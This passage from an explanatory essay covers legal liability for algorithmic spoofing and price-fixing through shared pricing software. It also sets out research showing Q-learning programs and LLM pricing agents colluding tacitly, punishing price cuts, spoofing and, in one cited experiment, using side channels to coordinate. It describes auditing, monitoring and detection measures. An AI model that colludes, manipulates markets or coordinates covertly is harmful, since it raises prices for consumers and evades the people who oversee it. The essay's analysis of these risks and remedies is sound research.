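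If the futures firm's program did the same in a real American market, most elements of the offence would be present. The program placed orders and cancelled them before execution, and a court could attribute those orders to the firm. The missing element is an intent to cancel at the time each order was placed. Neither the head of trading nor the developer had that intent, and the law does not recognise the program as having any. Researchers have proposed formal tests for telling a system's aims from its side effects, but a positive result would establish the program's aim, and the prosecution must prove a person's intent.

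The firm's fill rates might match Coscia's. His supported an inference of intent because he had commissioned the rules that produced them. A jury that saw only the figures might draw the same conclusion about the head of trading. To rebut it, she would need her instructions and the training records, if the firm had kept them.

Some manipulation that an algorithm learns might not be spoofing even if a person had planned it. Cartea and his co-authors treat spoofing as a special case in which the market maker prefers that nobody fill the misleading orders. In other cases, the order moves the price, but the market maker would also welcome a fill. Under the reasoning in *Smith*, a trader willing to have an order filled under some conditions does not intend to cancel it. Article 12 could still cover such an order if it gave a misleading signal.

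The CFTC's Regulation 180.1 gives American regulators a partial alternative to proving intent, because it prohibits using a manipulative device or a scheme to defraud "intentionally or recklessly". If the head of trading knew about experiments like Byrd's and put the program into service without checking for spoofing, the agency could argue that she was reckless. That argument would be weaker if she had never heard of the danger. The agency would also still have to show that the program's orders amounted to a manipulative device.

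Her position would change if a compliance officer showed her what the program was doing and she left it running. She would then know it would almost certainly cancel its next large orders. *Coscia* and *Smith* do not settle whether that knowledge is enough to establish intent to cancel, because the juries in both cases found that the defendants wanted to avoid the trades. But a jury could reasonably conclude that someone who knows how a program makes its money, and keeps it running for that reason, wants it to keep making money that way.

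In his last experiment, Byrd used his spoofing detector to reduce the trading system's rewards whenever its behaviour resembled spoofing. The system stopped spoofing and remained profitable, though it earned less than before. This suggests how a firm might prevent the problem. If the futures firm had installed a similar detector and the head of trading had switched it off to recover the lost profit, a prosecutor could show the jury a specific human decision, much like Coscia's instructions to Park.

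## Antitrust cases: finding an agreement behind shared pricing software

Plaintiffs in price-fixing cases have to prove that several firms committed to the same plan, whereas prosecutors in the spoofing cases had to prove what one trader wanted. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute since 1890, prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that unreasonably restrains trade. Two competing hotels that agree to raise their rates break this rule, but a hotel that raises its rates on its own does not, however much it charges.

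Many landlords and hotels now buy software that recommends prices, and competitors often buy it from the same company. These competitors may never discuss prices with each other, so tenants and guests who sue them have to show that they used the software as part of a common plan.

### How courts infer an agreement

Firms can agree without signing anything or even meeting. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and some neighbouring states, described one form of the required agreement as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Several firms must share this mental element, because each has to know of the scheme and join it.

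Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. One raises its price by five cents, and the other sees the sign and does the same. Each realises that a price cut would only start a price war. This is parallel pricing, and it is lawful if each station decides for itself, even though drivers pay as much as they would if the owners had agreed on the price.

Plaintiffs with only circumstantial evidence must show more than parallel prices. Courts call the additional evidence "plus factors". The Third Circuit recognises three main kinds: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational for a firm facing real competition, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. Motive and apparently irrational conduct are weaker evidence in a market with few sellers, where a firm may keep its price high simply because it expects the others to match any cut.

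Courts also distinguish horizontal agreements, which are between competitors, from vertical ones, which are between firms at different stages of supply, such as a manufacturer and a shop. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a central firm (the hub) that deals with each of them. The plaintiff must also prove an agreement among the competitors themselves, which lawyers call the rim.

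Agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal *per se*. Judge Carlos Bea explained in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) that once a plaintiff has proved such an agreement, the court does not inquire into its actual effects or the parties' intentions. Courts judge most other restraints under the rule of reason, examining the market and weighing harm to competition against any benefits. Rule-of-reason cases are much slower and harder to win, so a plaintiff's chances depend heavily on whether the competitors agreed with each other or only with their software supplier.

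### When people agree and code carries out the agreement

David Topkins sold posters on Amazon's marketplace. In 2013, he and some competing sellers agreed on prices for certain posters and agreed to use pricing software to coordinate them. Topkins wrote the code that made his company's software follow the agreement. In *United States v. Topkins* (2015), he pleaded guilty to price-fixing and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

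The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that a criminal antitrust case requires proof of intent, but courts generally treat knowingly joining a price-fixing agreement as enough. Topkins had done that before his program changed any prices. His code, much like Michael Coscia's cancellation rules, was useful evidence because it showed that he had carried out the plan. There would have been no agreement if he had simply told his software to match the other sellers' prices without ever contacting them, though the price records might have looked similar.

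### Agreeing through a platform

Competitors can also join a plan that someone else proposes. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they require other cinemas to charge minimum ticket prices. Each letter named all eight as recipients. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court ruled that their agreement with each other could be inferred, because each knew that the plan depended on the others taking part and that the others had received the same proposal.

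The EU Court of Justice considered an electronic version of this letter in *Eturas* (2016). About 30 Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through an online booking system called E-TURAS. In August 2009, the system's administrator sent them a message through it announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply the cap. An agency had to take extra technical steps to offer a larger discount. Lithuania's competition authority fined the agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

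EU law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so it covers looser coordination than the Sherman Act does. The Court of Justice held that sending agencies a message about a discount cap did not by itself prove that they knew about the cap. If other consistent evidence also suggested that an agency knew, a national court could presume that it did, but the agency had to have a chance to rebut this, for example by showing that it had not opened the message. If an agency knew about the cap and did not object, the court could also presume that it had gone along with it. The agency could rebut that presumption by showing that it had publicly distanced itself from the cap, reported it to the authorities or regularly given larger discounts.

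The presumption in *Eturas* is harder on the recipient than the American approach in *Sulyma*, where posting information on a website was not enough to prove that a visitor knew it. The presumption still concerns what the agency actually knew, but the authority does not have to prove that someone at each agency read the message.

In *Meyer v. Kalanick* (2016), Uber customer Spencer Meyer sued Travis Kalanick, then the company's chief executive. Meyer alleged that Uber drivers, who would otherwise compete on price, had agreed to charge whatever fare Uber's algorithm set. Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal district court in Manhattan refused to dismiss the case. He reasoned that drivers signed up knowing that others were accepting the same fares, which made it safe to give up competing on price. The case then went to arbitration, as Uber's terms of service required, and the arbitrator ruled in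 Uber's favour in 2020.

Drivers could not charge more than the app's fare, and everyone knew that the app set fares for all of them. Hotels and landlords that use pricing software usually make the final decision on their prices, and it is less clear what they know about each other.

### What competitors supplied

The main American cases concern three software companies. RealPage and Yardi recommend rents to landlords, and Cendyn recommends room rates to hotels. Hotel guests sued Cendyn and its customers in Las Vegas (*Gibson*) and in Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*). Both cases involve Cendyn's GuestRev program and include Caesars Entertainment as a defendant. The guests lost their appeal in *Gibson* but won their appeal in *Cornish-Adebiyi*.

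The guests in both cases alleged that hotels continually gave the software confidential data about their prices and occupancy. Bea said that the Las Vegas guests never alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to make recommendations to another, and that his analysis might have been different if they had. The Atlantic City guests, however, alleged that the software analysed each hotel's data together with the same type of data from its competitors.

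A hotel would not normally want to tell its rivals how many of its rooms are empty. If it gives that information to a system that also advises them, it presumably expects something in return. The exchange is not illegal in itself, but it can support an inference of agreement. Without such an exchange, the software is more like the market research firm that Bea imagined, which tells every hotel on the Las Vegas Strip that guests like to sleep late. Each hotel might then sell late check-outs, but it would still want to win guests from the others.

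Data sharing was also central to the rental cases. In 2023, the federal judge in Nashville overseeing the tenants' lawsuits against RealPage wrote that its software "spits out price recommendations based on that private competitor data" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2024). In *Duffy v. Yardi*, tenants in Washington state sued Yardi and ten landlords. Judge Robert Lasnik thought their allegations were like those in *RealPage*, because Yardi had advertised software that would work as promised only if each landlord shared confidential data.

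How the software uses data is a question of fact, and plaintiffs can be wrong about it. In October 2025, a California trial court ruled for Yardi without a trial in a separate case, *Mach v. Yardi*. The parties had first exchanged evidence on whether the software used customers' pricing data at all, and Yardi's evidence was decisive. Inside Class Actions, a law blog, calls this the first summary judgment ruling on algorithmic price-fixing. A summary judgment ruling tests the evidence, whereas *Gibson* and *Cornish-Adebiyi* concerned motions to dismiss, where courts assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

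### What competitors knew

Firms cannot commit to a common plan unless they know there is one. The Atlantic City guests alleged that each hotel knew its recommended rates drew on confidential data from all of them, and knew that the others were aware of this too. They also alleged that Cendyn told the hotels that sharing one algorithm would bring much higher prices than each could get separately. If they can prove this, Cendyn's sales pitch would resemble the letter in *Interstate Circuit*.

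At trial, the guests would have to show what people at each hotel understood, perhaps through sales presentations and emails. The Justice Department found such evidence when it investigated RealPage. According to its 2024 complaint, a landlord said that RealPage's algorithm used other subscribers' proprietary data to suggest rents, and added, "That's classic price fixing."

Knowing that competitors use the same software is much weaker evidence of an agreement. The Las Vegas hotels adopted Cendyn's products over about a decade, beginning with Caesars in 2004. Bea wrote that even if each hotel had known about the others' choice, choosing the same product would still be parallel conduct. Any other rule might bar a business from hiring the best accountant or research firm in town because a competitor had already hired it.

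The two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, took a broader view. They argued that a company can invite competitors to act together and that the competitors can accept by signing up with it, without any direct agreement among themselves (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2025). In *Duffy*, Lasnik accepted much the same theory. He declined to dismiss the case even though the landlords had not met as a group, Multifamily Dive reported.

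The theory works only if the invitation discloses a joint plan. A landlord who buys software advertised as a way to forecast demand has agreed only to buy forecasts, even if the software company privately hopes to raise rents across the city. If the advertisement promises higher rents through shared confidential data, signing up is much stronger evidence of the landlord's intent.

### What competitors accepted

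In both hotel cases, the guests alleged that hotels accepted Cendyn's recommendations 90% of the time. Only hotel employees with special permission could override a price. The Atlantic City guests added that Cendyn told hotels to override prices only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances" and scored them on how often they did it.

The Third Circuit thought this rate supported an inference that the hotels had agreed to follow the software. Their freedom to depart from its prices was no defence, since under a long-standing rule "[p]rices are fixed when they are agreed upon", even if the conspirators sometimes deviate. Bea accepted that a right to override would not protect hotels that had agreed to follow recommendations. But he pointed out that a hotel may follow them because it trusts them or because doing so is easy.

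A 90% acceptance rate is ambiguous by itself, because hotels would also usually follow good advice. It is more useful to know whether they followed the software when a hotel competing for guests would have had good reason not to. Casino hotels traditionally kept rooms cheap because guests gamble. The Atlantic City guests alleged that between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022, the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

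The Third Circuit reasoned that a hotel with empty rooms would ordinarily cut its rates to attract gamblers, unless it knew that the others would not cut theirs. The judges could "think of no other explanation", which seems too strong. Rooms brought in about 11% of the industry's revenue in 2017 and about 19% in 2019, according to official figures cited in the opinion, so a hotel acting alone might have decided that rooms had become worth selling at a profit. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, showed no clear trend in its prices, and its occupancy mostly rose. The allegations were still enough at this stage, when the guests had to show only that an agreement was plausible.

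The hotels also argued that they could not have conspired because they had signed up at different times over 14 years. The Third Circuit replied that the relevant conduct was their continued use of the software from 2018, not its purchase. The judges added that software that adapts to new data may make collusion possible long after the first customer buys it. A hotel could therefore buy an innocent forecasting tool and later discover that it had become a way to coordinate prices. What the hotel knew after that discovery would matter much more than what it knew when it signed the contract.

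### How far the two appeals courts disagree

The Atlantic City decision conflicts with the Las Vegas one less than it appears to, although Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes it as a break. On appeal, the Las Vegas guests abandoned their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. They argued only that each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn restrained trade and that the licences together raised prices.

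A Ninth Circuit panel rejected that argument on August 15, 2025. The panel found that a licence to use Cendyn's pricing software did not limit what a hotel could charge or prevent it from using other software. It also found that the licence was not a vertical agreement in the market for hotel rooms, because Cendyn gave hotels advice, much as a tax adviser would, and did not supply anything that went into the rooms themselves. The panel did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it gives someone else binding control over its prices.

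The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group that favours strong enforcement, objects that the decision creates a category of agreements that courts need not test under the rule of reason. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, it argues that this would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny even though experts agree that it can raise prices. The objection is good where many competitors use the software and rents or room rates rise as a result, but nobody can prove a common plan. Bea answered that without such a category, a hotel might have to defend its room prices in court whenever it hired a painter. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on April 20, 2026.

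In the Atlantic City case, a trial judge had dismissed the guests' claim because they had not adequately alleged a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. The Third Circuit reversed on July 29, 2026, and sent the case back. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that put the same pricing formula into their spreadsheets would now be breaking the law. The court replied that a spreadsheet doesn't pool its users' confidential information. It used a comparison from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission: if "a guy named Bob" may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing information and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

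### RealPage and Yardi in late 2026

The rental cases have produced more settlements than rulings on what landlords agreed to. In October 2026, the federal court in Nashville approved settlements giving renters nearly $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). The lawsuits named RealPage and about 50 of the country's largest apartment owners and operators. Because the defendants settled, no jury decided whether the landlords had a common plan.

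The Justice Department reached its own settlement with RealPage in November 2025, which Patterson Belknap discusses alongside the private cases. Under the proposed judgment, the software may not use other landlords' confidential data to calculate rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. The company must also redesign features that held back price cuts or aligned competing users' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

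These terms regulate the data landlords supply and how the software uses it, so enforcing them does not require proof of what a landlord intended. They also make it harder to infer an agreement from future use of the software, because a landlord whose recommendations are based on public rents and old data gets much less help from competitors.

Several states are still pursuing RealPage. A federal judge in Tennessee allowed the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia to seek fines and court orders, but not compensation for residents covered by the private settlements, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

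In *Duffy*, Lasnik ruled in December 2024 that the tenants could pursue their claim as *per se* illegal price-fixing. Morgan Lewis' *US District Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims* (2024) calls this an apparent split with the Nashville court, which had chosen the rule of reason for RealPage. In March 2026, Lasnik dismissed some out-of-state landlords because his court had no jurisdiction over them, according to Multifamily Dive. In the autumn he largely denied Yardi's request for summary judgment and allowed the tenants to seek evidence from landlords, as Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit* reports. Yardi therefore remains a defendant in federal court, although it has won in a California court.

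### California's AB 325

Some legislatures have tried to make these cases easier to bring. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust statute, and applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm broadly, as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data, confidential or not, to influence a price or other commercial term.

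The law firm Pillsbury explains that the statute creates two kinds of liability. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. The coercion rule does not require a common plan among competitors. It might cover a software company that threatened to cut off customers who ignored its prices. The case would be weaker against a company that only scored customers on their overrides, as Cendyn allegedly did.

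AB 325 also changes what a plaintiff must plead. A complaint under the Cartwright Act need only make a conspiracy plausible, without alleging facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. This helps plaintiffs who cannot learn how a company's software works until a court orders the company to disclose it. The change does not lower the standard of proof at trial. It would have helped the tenants in *Mach* little, because they lost on the evidence.

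Critics disagree about whether the statute does too little or too much. A Mondaq article, *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms*, argues that it may not prohibit much that was legal before, since a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025), which analyzed an earlier version of the bill, presented it as a clarification of existing law. Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, likewise describes the conspiracy rule as covering the same conduct with a lower pleading standard. Businesses worry mainly about that pleading standard, because antitrust cases are expensive to defend and a firm that bought ordinary software might settle a weak claim once a judge refuses to dismiss it.

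### New York's rental-pricing law

New York went further, but only for housing. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 340-B*, in force since December 2025, covers software that performs a "coordinating function". This software collects information such as rents, vacancies or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord who "knowingly or with reckless disregard" sets rents based on those recommendations has made an unlawful agreement.

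The statute treats following the recommendations as an agreement, so a plaintiff does not have to prove that landlords agreed with each other in the ordinary sense. The mental element becomes each landlord's own knowledge or recklessness, presumably about what the software does. A landlord who reads in a brochure that the software uses other landlords' rents, and then follows its advice, could be liable without knowing whether anyone else does the same. A landlord who never asks where the recommendations come from might be reckless, but only if there was some reason to suspect that they drew on other landlords' rents.

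One objection to New York's law is that it can punish a landlord who had no common plan with anyone. The law may also cover harmless software. In *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025), HSF Kramer considers whether the law applies to programs that use only public data, such as advertised rents. If it does, a landlord could read competitors' advertisements and adjust the rent by hand but could not use software to do the same.

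RealPage challenged the law on First Amendment free-speech grounds. On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni of the federal district court in Manhattan temporarily blocked the provision on landlords who follow recommendations. According to Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, Caproni held that the recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them. A law restricting such speech must reasonably fit its purpose. She thought RealPage was likely to show that this one did not, though she called the decision a "close call".

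New York Attorney General Letitia James had argued that RealPage's challenge would undermine antitrust enforcement (May, *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*, 2026). Her argument has some merit, because people usually fix prices by talking, and the First Amendment does not protect those conversations. But courts can punish them because they form an agreement. The blocked provision applies even when a landlord has only followed advice, so New York has to justify restricting the advice itself. James asked Caproni to reconsider, and RealPage has opposed the request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). The rest of the statute remains in force.

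Both states' laws target software that combines competitors' data. They are poorly suited to firms that each run a separate program, even though such programs have learned in experiments to keep prices high on their own.

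## Learning algorithms that raise prices without any agreement

Suppose two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road each buy a pricing program. The programs come from different suppliers and share no data, and each owner sets profit as the program's only goal. A few months later, both stations have raised their prices. When one program cuts its price, the other does too, and after a few days both prices return to the higher level.

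In tacit collusion, firms keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement because a price cut would bring retaliation. People can do this, but economists have generally thought it very difficult. If learning algorithms are better at it, customers could pay prices as high as a cartel would charge, even though no firms agreed to fix them.

### How a program learns to punish a price cut

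Many of the experiments use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that updates an estimated value for each price. The program keeps a table of situations, such as both stations having charged €1.80 in the previous period. For each price it could charge in a situation, the table holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow. The program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to those with the highest estimates. After each period it updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

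new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate, α, determines how much each new result changes the estimate, and the discount factor, δ, determines how much future profit counts compared with current profit.

Suppose δ is 0.95. Keeping the price high earns 6 this period and leads to a situation worth 120, so its value is 6 + 0.95 × 120 = 120. Undercutting the other station earns 9. If the rival did not react, the next situation would still be worth 120, and the cut would be worth 123. But if the rival usually responds with low prices, the next situation may be worth only 110, and the cut is then worth 113.5. After enough experiments, the program keeps its price high, although nobody programmed it to expect retaliation. The rival learns to retaliate in the same way, because a low price has the highest estimate in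 its table once someone has cut.

### The founding experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market to test whether learning algorithms raise prices without any agreement. Two firms with equal costs sold similar but not identical products. Each firm's Q-learning program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous period. The programs could not communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and normally ended a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

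They measured profit on a scale where 0% is what the firms earn when each sets its best price against the other's without regard to the future, and 100% is what a monopolist that owned both would earn. The programs averaged 85% in the main experiment, which had two firms, 64% with three firms, and 56% with four.

High prices could simply mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning programs restricted output even when they had no memory and so could not punish rivals. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and watched how prices changed afterward.

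The other program retaliated. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it cut its price by about 13%, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then gradually recovered, usually within five to seven periods. The program that cut its price first lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and cutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs then charged even less than the forced price, which makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain as a gradual return to their earlier prices.

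The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment possible, by testing programs that had no memory or gave little weight to future profit. These programs priced almost competitively. Together with the results of the forced price cuts, this is good evidence that the original programs had learned a strategy for keeping prices high.

### Objections to the experiment

The programs learned slowly, needing about 850,000 periods to settle with typical settings, or several years even if each period lasted only a few minutes. Calvano and colleagues replied that profits began to rise much earlier and that firms could train programs before using them. But when they paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%. Profits recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, so earlier training helped, but most of the coordination was specific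 to the original pair.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) make a more damaging criticism in *Artificial Collusion*. The simulated competitors all use the same algorithm, start at the same moment, and share the same settings and list of possible prices. They also keep using Q-learning even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. The critics think real firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise this closely, and ordinary antitrust law would apply to such an agreement.

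The simulated market was also simple. When another firm entered and left at random, the profit measure fell below 60% and punishments became mild. Other changes mattered less. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) found that Q-learning programs adjusted their prices to booms and slumps much as economic theory predicts for colluding firms, which suggests that the result does not depend on constant demand.

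### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which have to disclose their prices. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between price and costs.

They did not know which stations had bought the software, so in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022) they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked at how often each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and local weather. They classified a station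 as an adopter if the sharpest breaks in at least two of these four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, which fits the timing of the software's arrival.

Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't. For example, a manager who expects margins to rise anyway might be more willing to pay for it. The researchers therefore used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt the software, since a brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology for reasons unrelated to any one location.

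Adoption increased margins by about 15%, but not at stations without local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins increased only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in areas where none did. In an earlier working paper, Assad reported a 28% increase where both stations in a two-station area adopted and no change where only one did, so the pattern is more certain than the exact size of the increase. Better demand forecasting alone probably doesn't explain the increase, because it should also have helped stations without competitors.

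After every station in an area had adopted pricing software, stations were more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Matching cuts resembles the punishment in the simulations, but a station may also do it just to keep its customers. The data do not show whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. If they did, a common supplier might have coordinated their prices, and the case would be closer to RealPage than to two independent programs.

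### Language models and the wording of a prompt

A language model needs no long training in a particular market, which largely answers the objection about time. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. The market was nearly identical to the one Calvano and colleagues used, but each run lasted only 300 periods. In each period, each copy received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own firm's results, wrote notes for its next turn and chose a price. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

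They compared two versions of the prompt, the written instructions a model receives, with 21 runs of each. Both included an instruction to explore different pricing strategies. The first also included the words "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

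Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level of about 1.47. Prices averaged 1.69 with the second prompt and were substantially higher with the first. With the first prompt, prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price of about 1.92, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. The extra fact about undercutting does not explain the difference, because models with the first prompt gave the right answer when the researchers asked about it. An owner could easily choose the first prompt without suspecting that it would raise prices more.

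The models' notes help explain the high prices, though only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, and most of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Its prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount.

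Wording can also have unexpected effects. The researchers rewrote the second prompt to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which should have made retaliation less of a deterrent. But the average price barely changed, and the notes mentioned price wars more often.

### Replications and larger studies

Fish and colleagues repeated the first prompt with the newer GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and found an average price of 1.79. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, but the average price under the second was below the competitive level. The finding that a prompt's wording affects prices therefore seems to apply more generally than the claim that language models always overcharge.

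In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose how much of several goods to produce divided the market between them. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports prices above the competitive level with five firms. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatically revising prompts to increase profit made the agents' coordination more stable. A firm that keeps whichever prompt earns the most could stabilise coordination in the same way without meaning to.

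In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when competitors differ, as they usually do outside a laboratory. They instructed their "patient" models to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers in the simulated market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
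| Two models with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Collusion was much weaker in most of the mixed markets, which supports the doubts of den Boer and colleagues. But a difference in size between the models had little effect, because the larger one led on price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers also reached higher prices than two, though more slowly. The main concern is therefore a market with a few sellers using similar models, and the German areas with two or three petrol stations may resemble such a market.

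### No communication, no agreement

The owners of the two petrol stations in the opening example have probably not broken current law. A court could attribute each program's prices to the station that uses it, but this would establish only that two stations charged high prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act also requires an agreement, and neither owner made a commitment to the other. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm's decision to adopt pricing software on its own would not violate competition law in most jurisdictions.

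Proving that the owners knew what their programs were doing would not help much. Suppose one owner reads a report showing that every price cut triggers retaliation, and leaves the program running because business is good. Station owners who set prices themselves and watch each other's signs also know that their rivals will retaliate against a price cut, and their parallel pricing is lawful.

EU law also covers coordination looser than an agreement, but in *Eturas* the travel agencies had at least received a message about the discount cap. Calvano and colleagues write that their programs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action", so an investigator may find no such message.

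Software agents that can send messages raise a harder question. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, in which language models used other available channels to collude. If two shops' software agents settled on a price by email, a court could attribute the emails to the shops. Electronic contracting statutes allow programs to form a contract that no person knows about. But it is unclear whether a "conscious commitment to a common scheme" can exist when nobody at either shop knew about the scheme.

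Officials are unlikely to accept ignorance as a complete answer. In 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official at the US Justice Department, said, "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues). But Glad was discussing what makes an antitrust compliance programme serious, and a poor programme is not itself a price-fixing agreement.

### Banning pricing rules

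Some economists would prohibit the pricing rules that sustain collusion, whether or not anyone agreed to them. For example, an authority might prohibit a program from answering one price cut with a week of much lower prices. Clark and Ershov explain that a program's rule is in its code, whereas a human manager's is hidden.

This works best when a person wrote the rule. An investigator can read a Q-learning program's whole table, but Calvano and colleagues could not describe a typical strategy because the strategies varied so much between sessions. A language model has no such table. Banning particular prompts would not solve the problem either, since nobody would think to ban an instruction to protect profitability.

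A ban could also prohibit competitive behaviour. If one station cuts its price by three cents and the other immediately does the same, drivers benefit that day, even if the prospect of being matched discourages future cuts. The rule would have to distinguish matching a discount from punishing it.

### Auditing the programs

Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies and courts could instead subpoena pricing algorithms and test how they behave in a simulation of the industry, which they could never do with a human manager. An obvious test would be to force a price cut and observe the response. Investigators would probably need the competitors' programs as well, because much of the coordination in the experiment disappeared when a program was paired with a new opponent.

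*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test that uses data collected by the seller's own algorithm. The test is based on regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by charging different prices while competitors' prices stayed the same. Suppose a station charges €1.90 every day, and the data show that €1.87 would have earned more on almost all of those days. A program that was only responding to the market should have found the better price. A program fails the test if its regret does not shrink over time.

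The test is an objective standard because it requires neither an agreement nor intent. It would also change what the law permits. Today, a station may lawfully keep its price at €1.90 because it expects a cut to €1.87 to start a price war. The test holds competitors' prices fixed, so that reason would not count.

Excessive prices are hard to identify in practice because sellers' costs differ, and €1.90 may be the right price for a station that pays more for its fuel. A follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), showed in experiments that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may be unable to detect excessive prices.

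Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the federal government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, firms in cases of prohibited conduct might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it. This would help investigators who cannot interpret a program, but a small shop that rents its software may not be able to explain it either.

### Liability after notice

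A narrower rule would make a firm liable only if it continued after a warning. An authority could test the two stations' programs together, show both owners that the programs punish price cuts, and give them a few months to fix the problem. The owners could not then claim ignorance, even if they had chosen not to run their own tests. The legislature would still have to make it unlawful to continue after a warning, because a warning does not create an agreement between competitors.

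The owners would also need to know what to change. An engineer can remove past prices from a program's memory, which is easier than making a human manager forget that a competitor might retaliate. Programs without memory priced almost competitively in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, though a real station using one might be slower to match a genuine discount.

Changing the prompt may not be enough. When Garra added a warning that the market was monitored, prices with the first prompt fell from 57% to 24% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. Deducting a penalty for persistent overcharging from the profits reported to the model lowered prices to 8%. These figures are rough because Garra ran each version only seven times per prompt, but they suggest that an owner should have to show that prices fell, not just that the instruction was better worded.

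### The case for leaving it lawful

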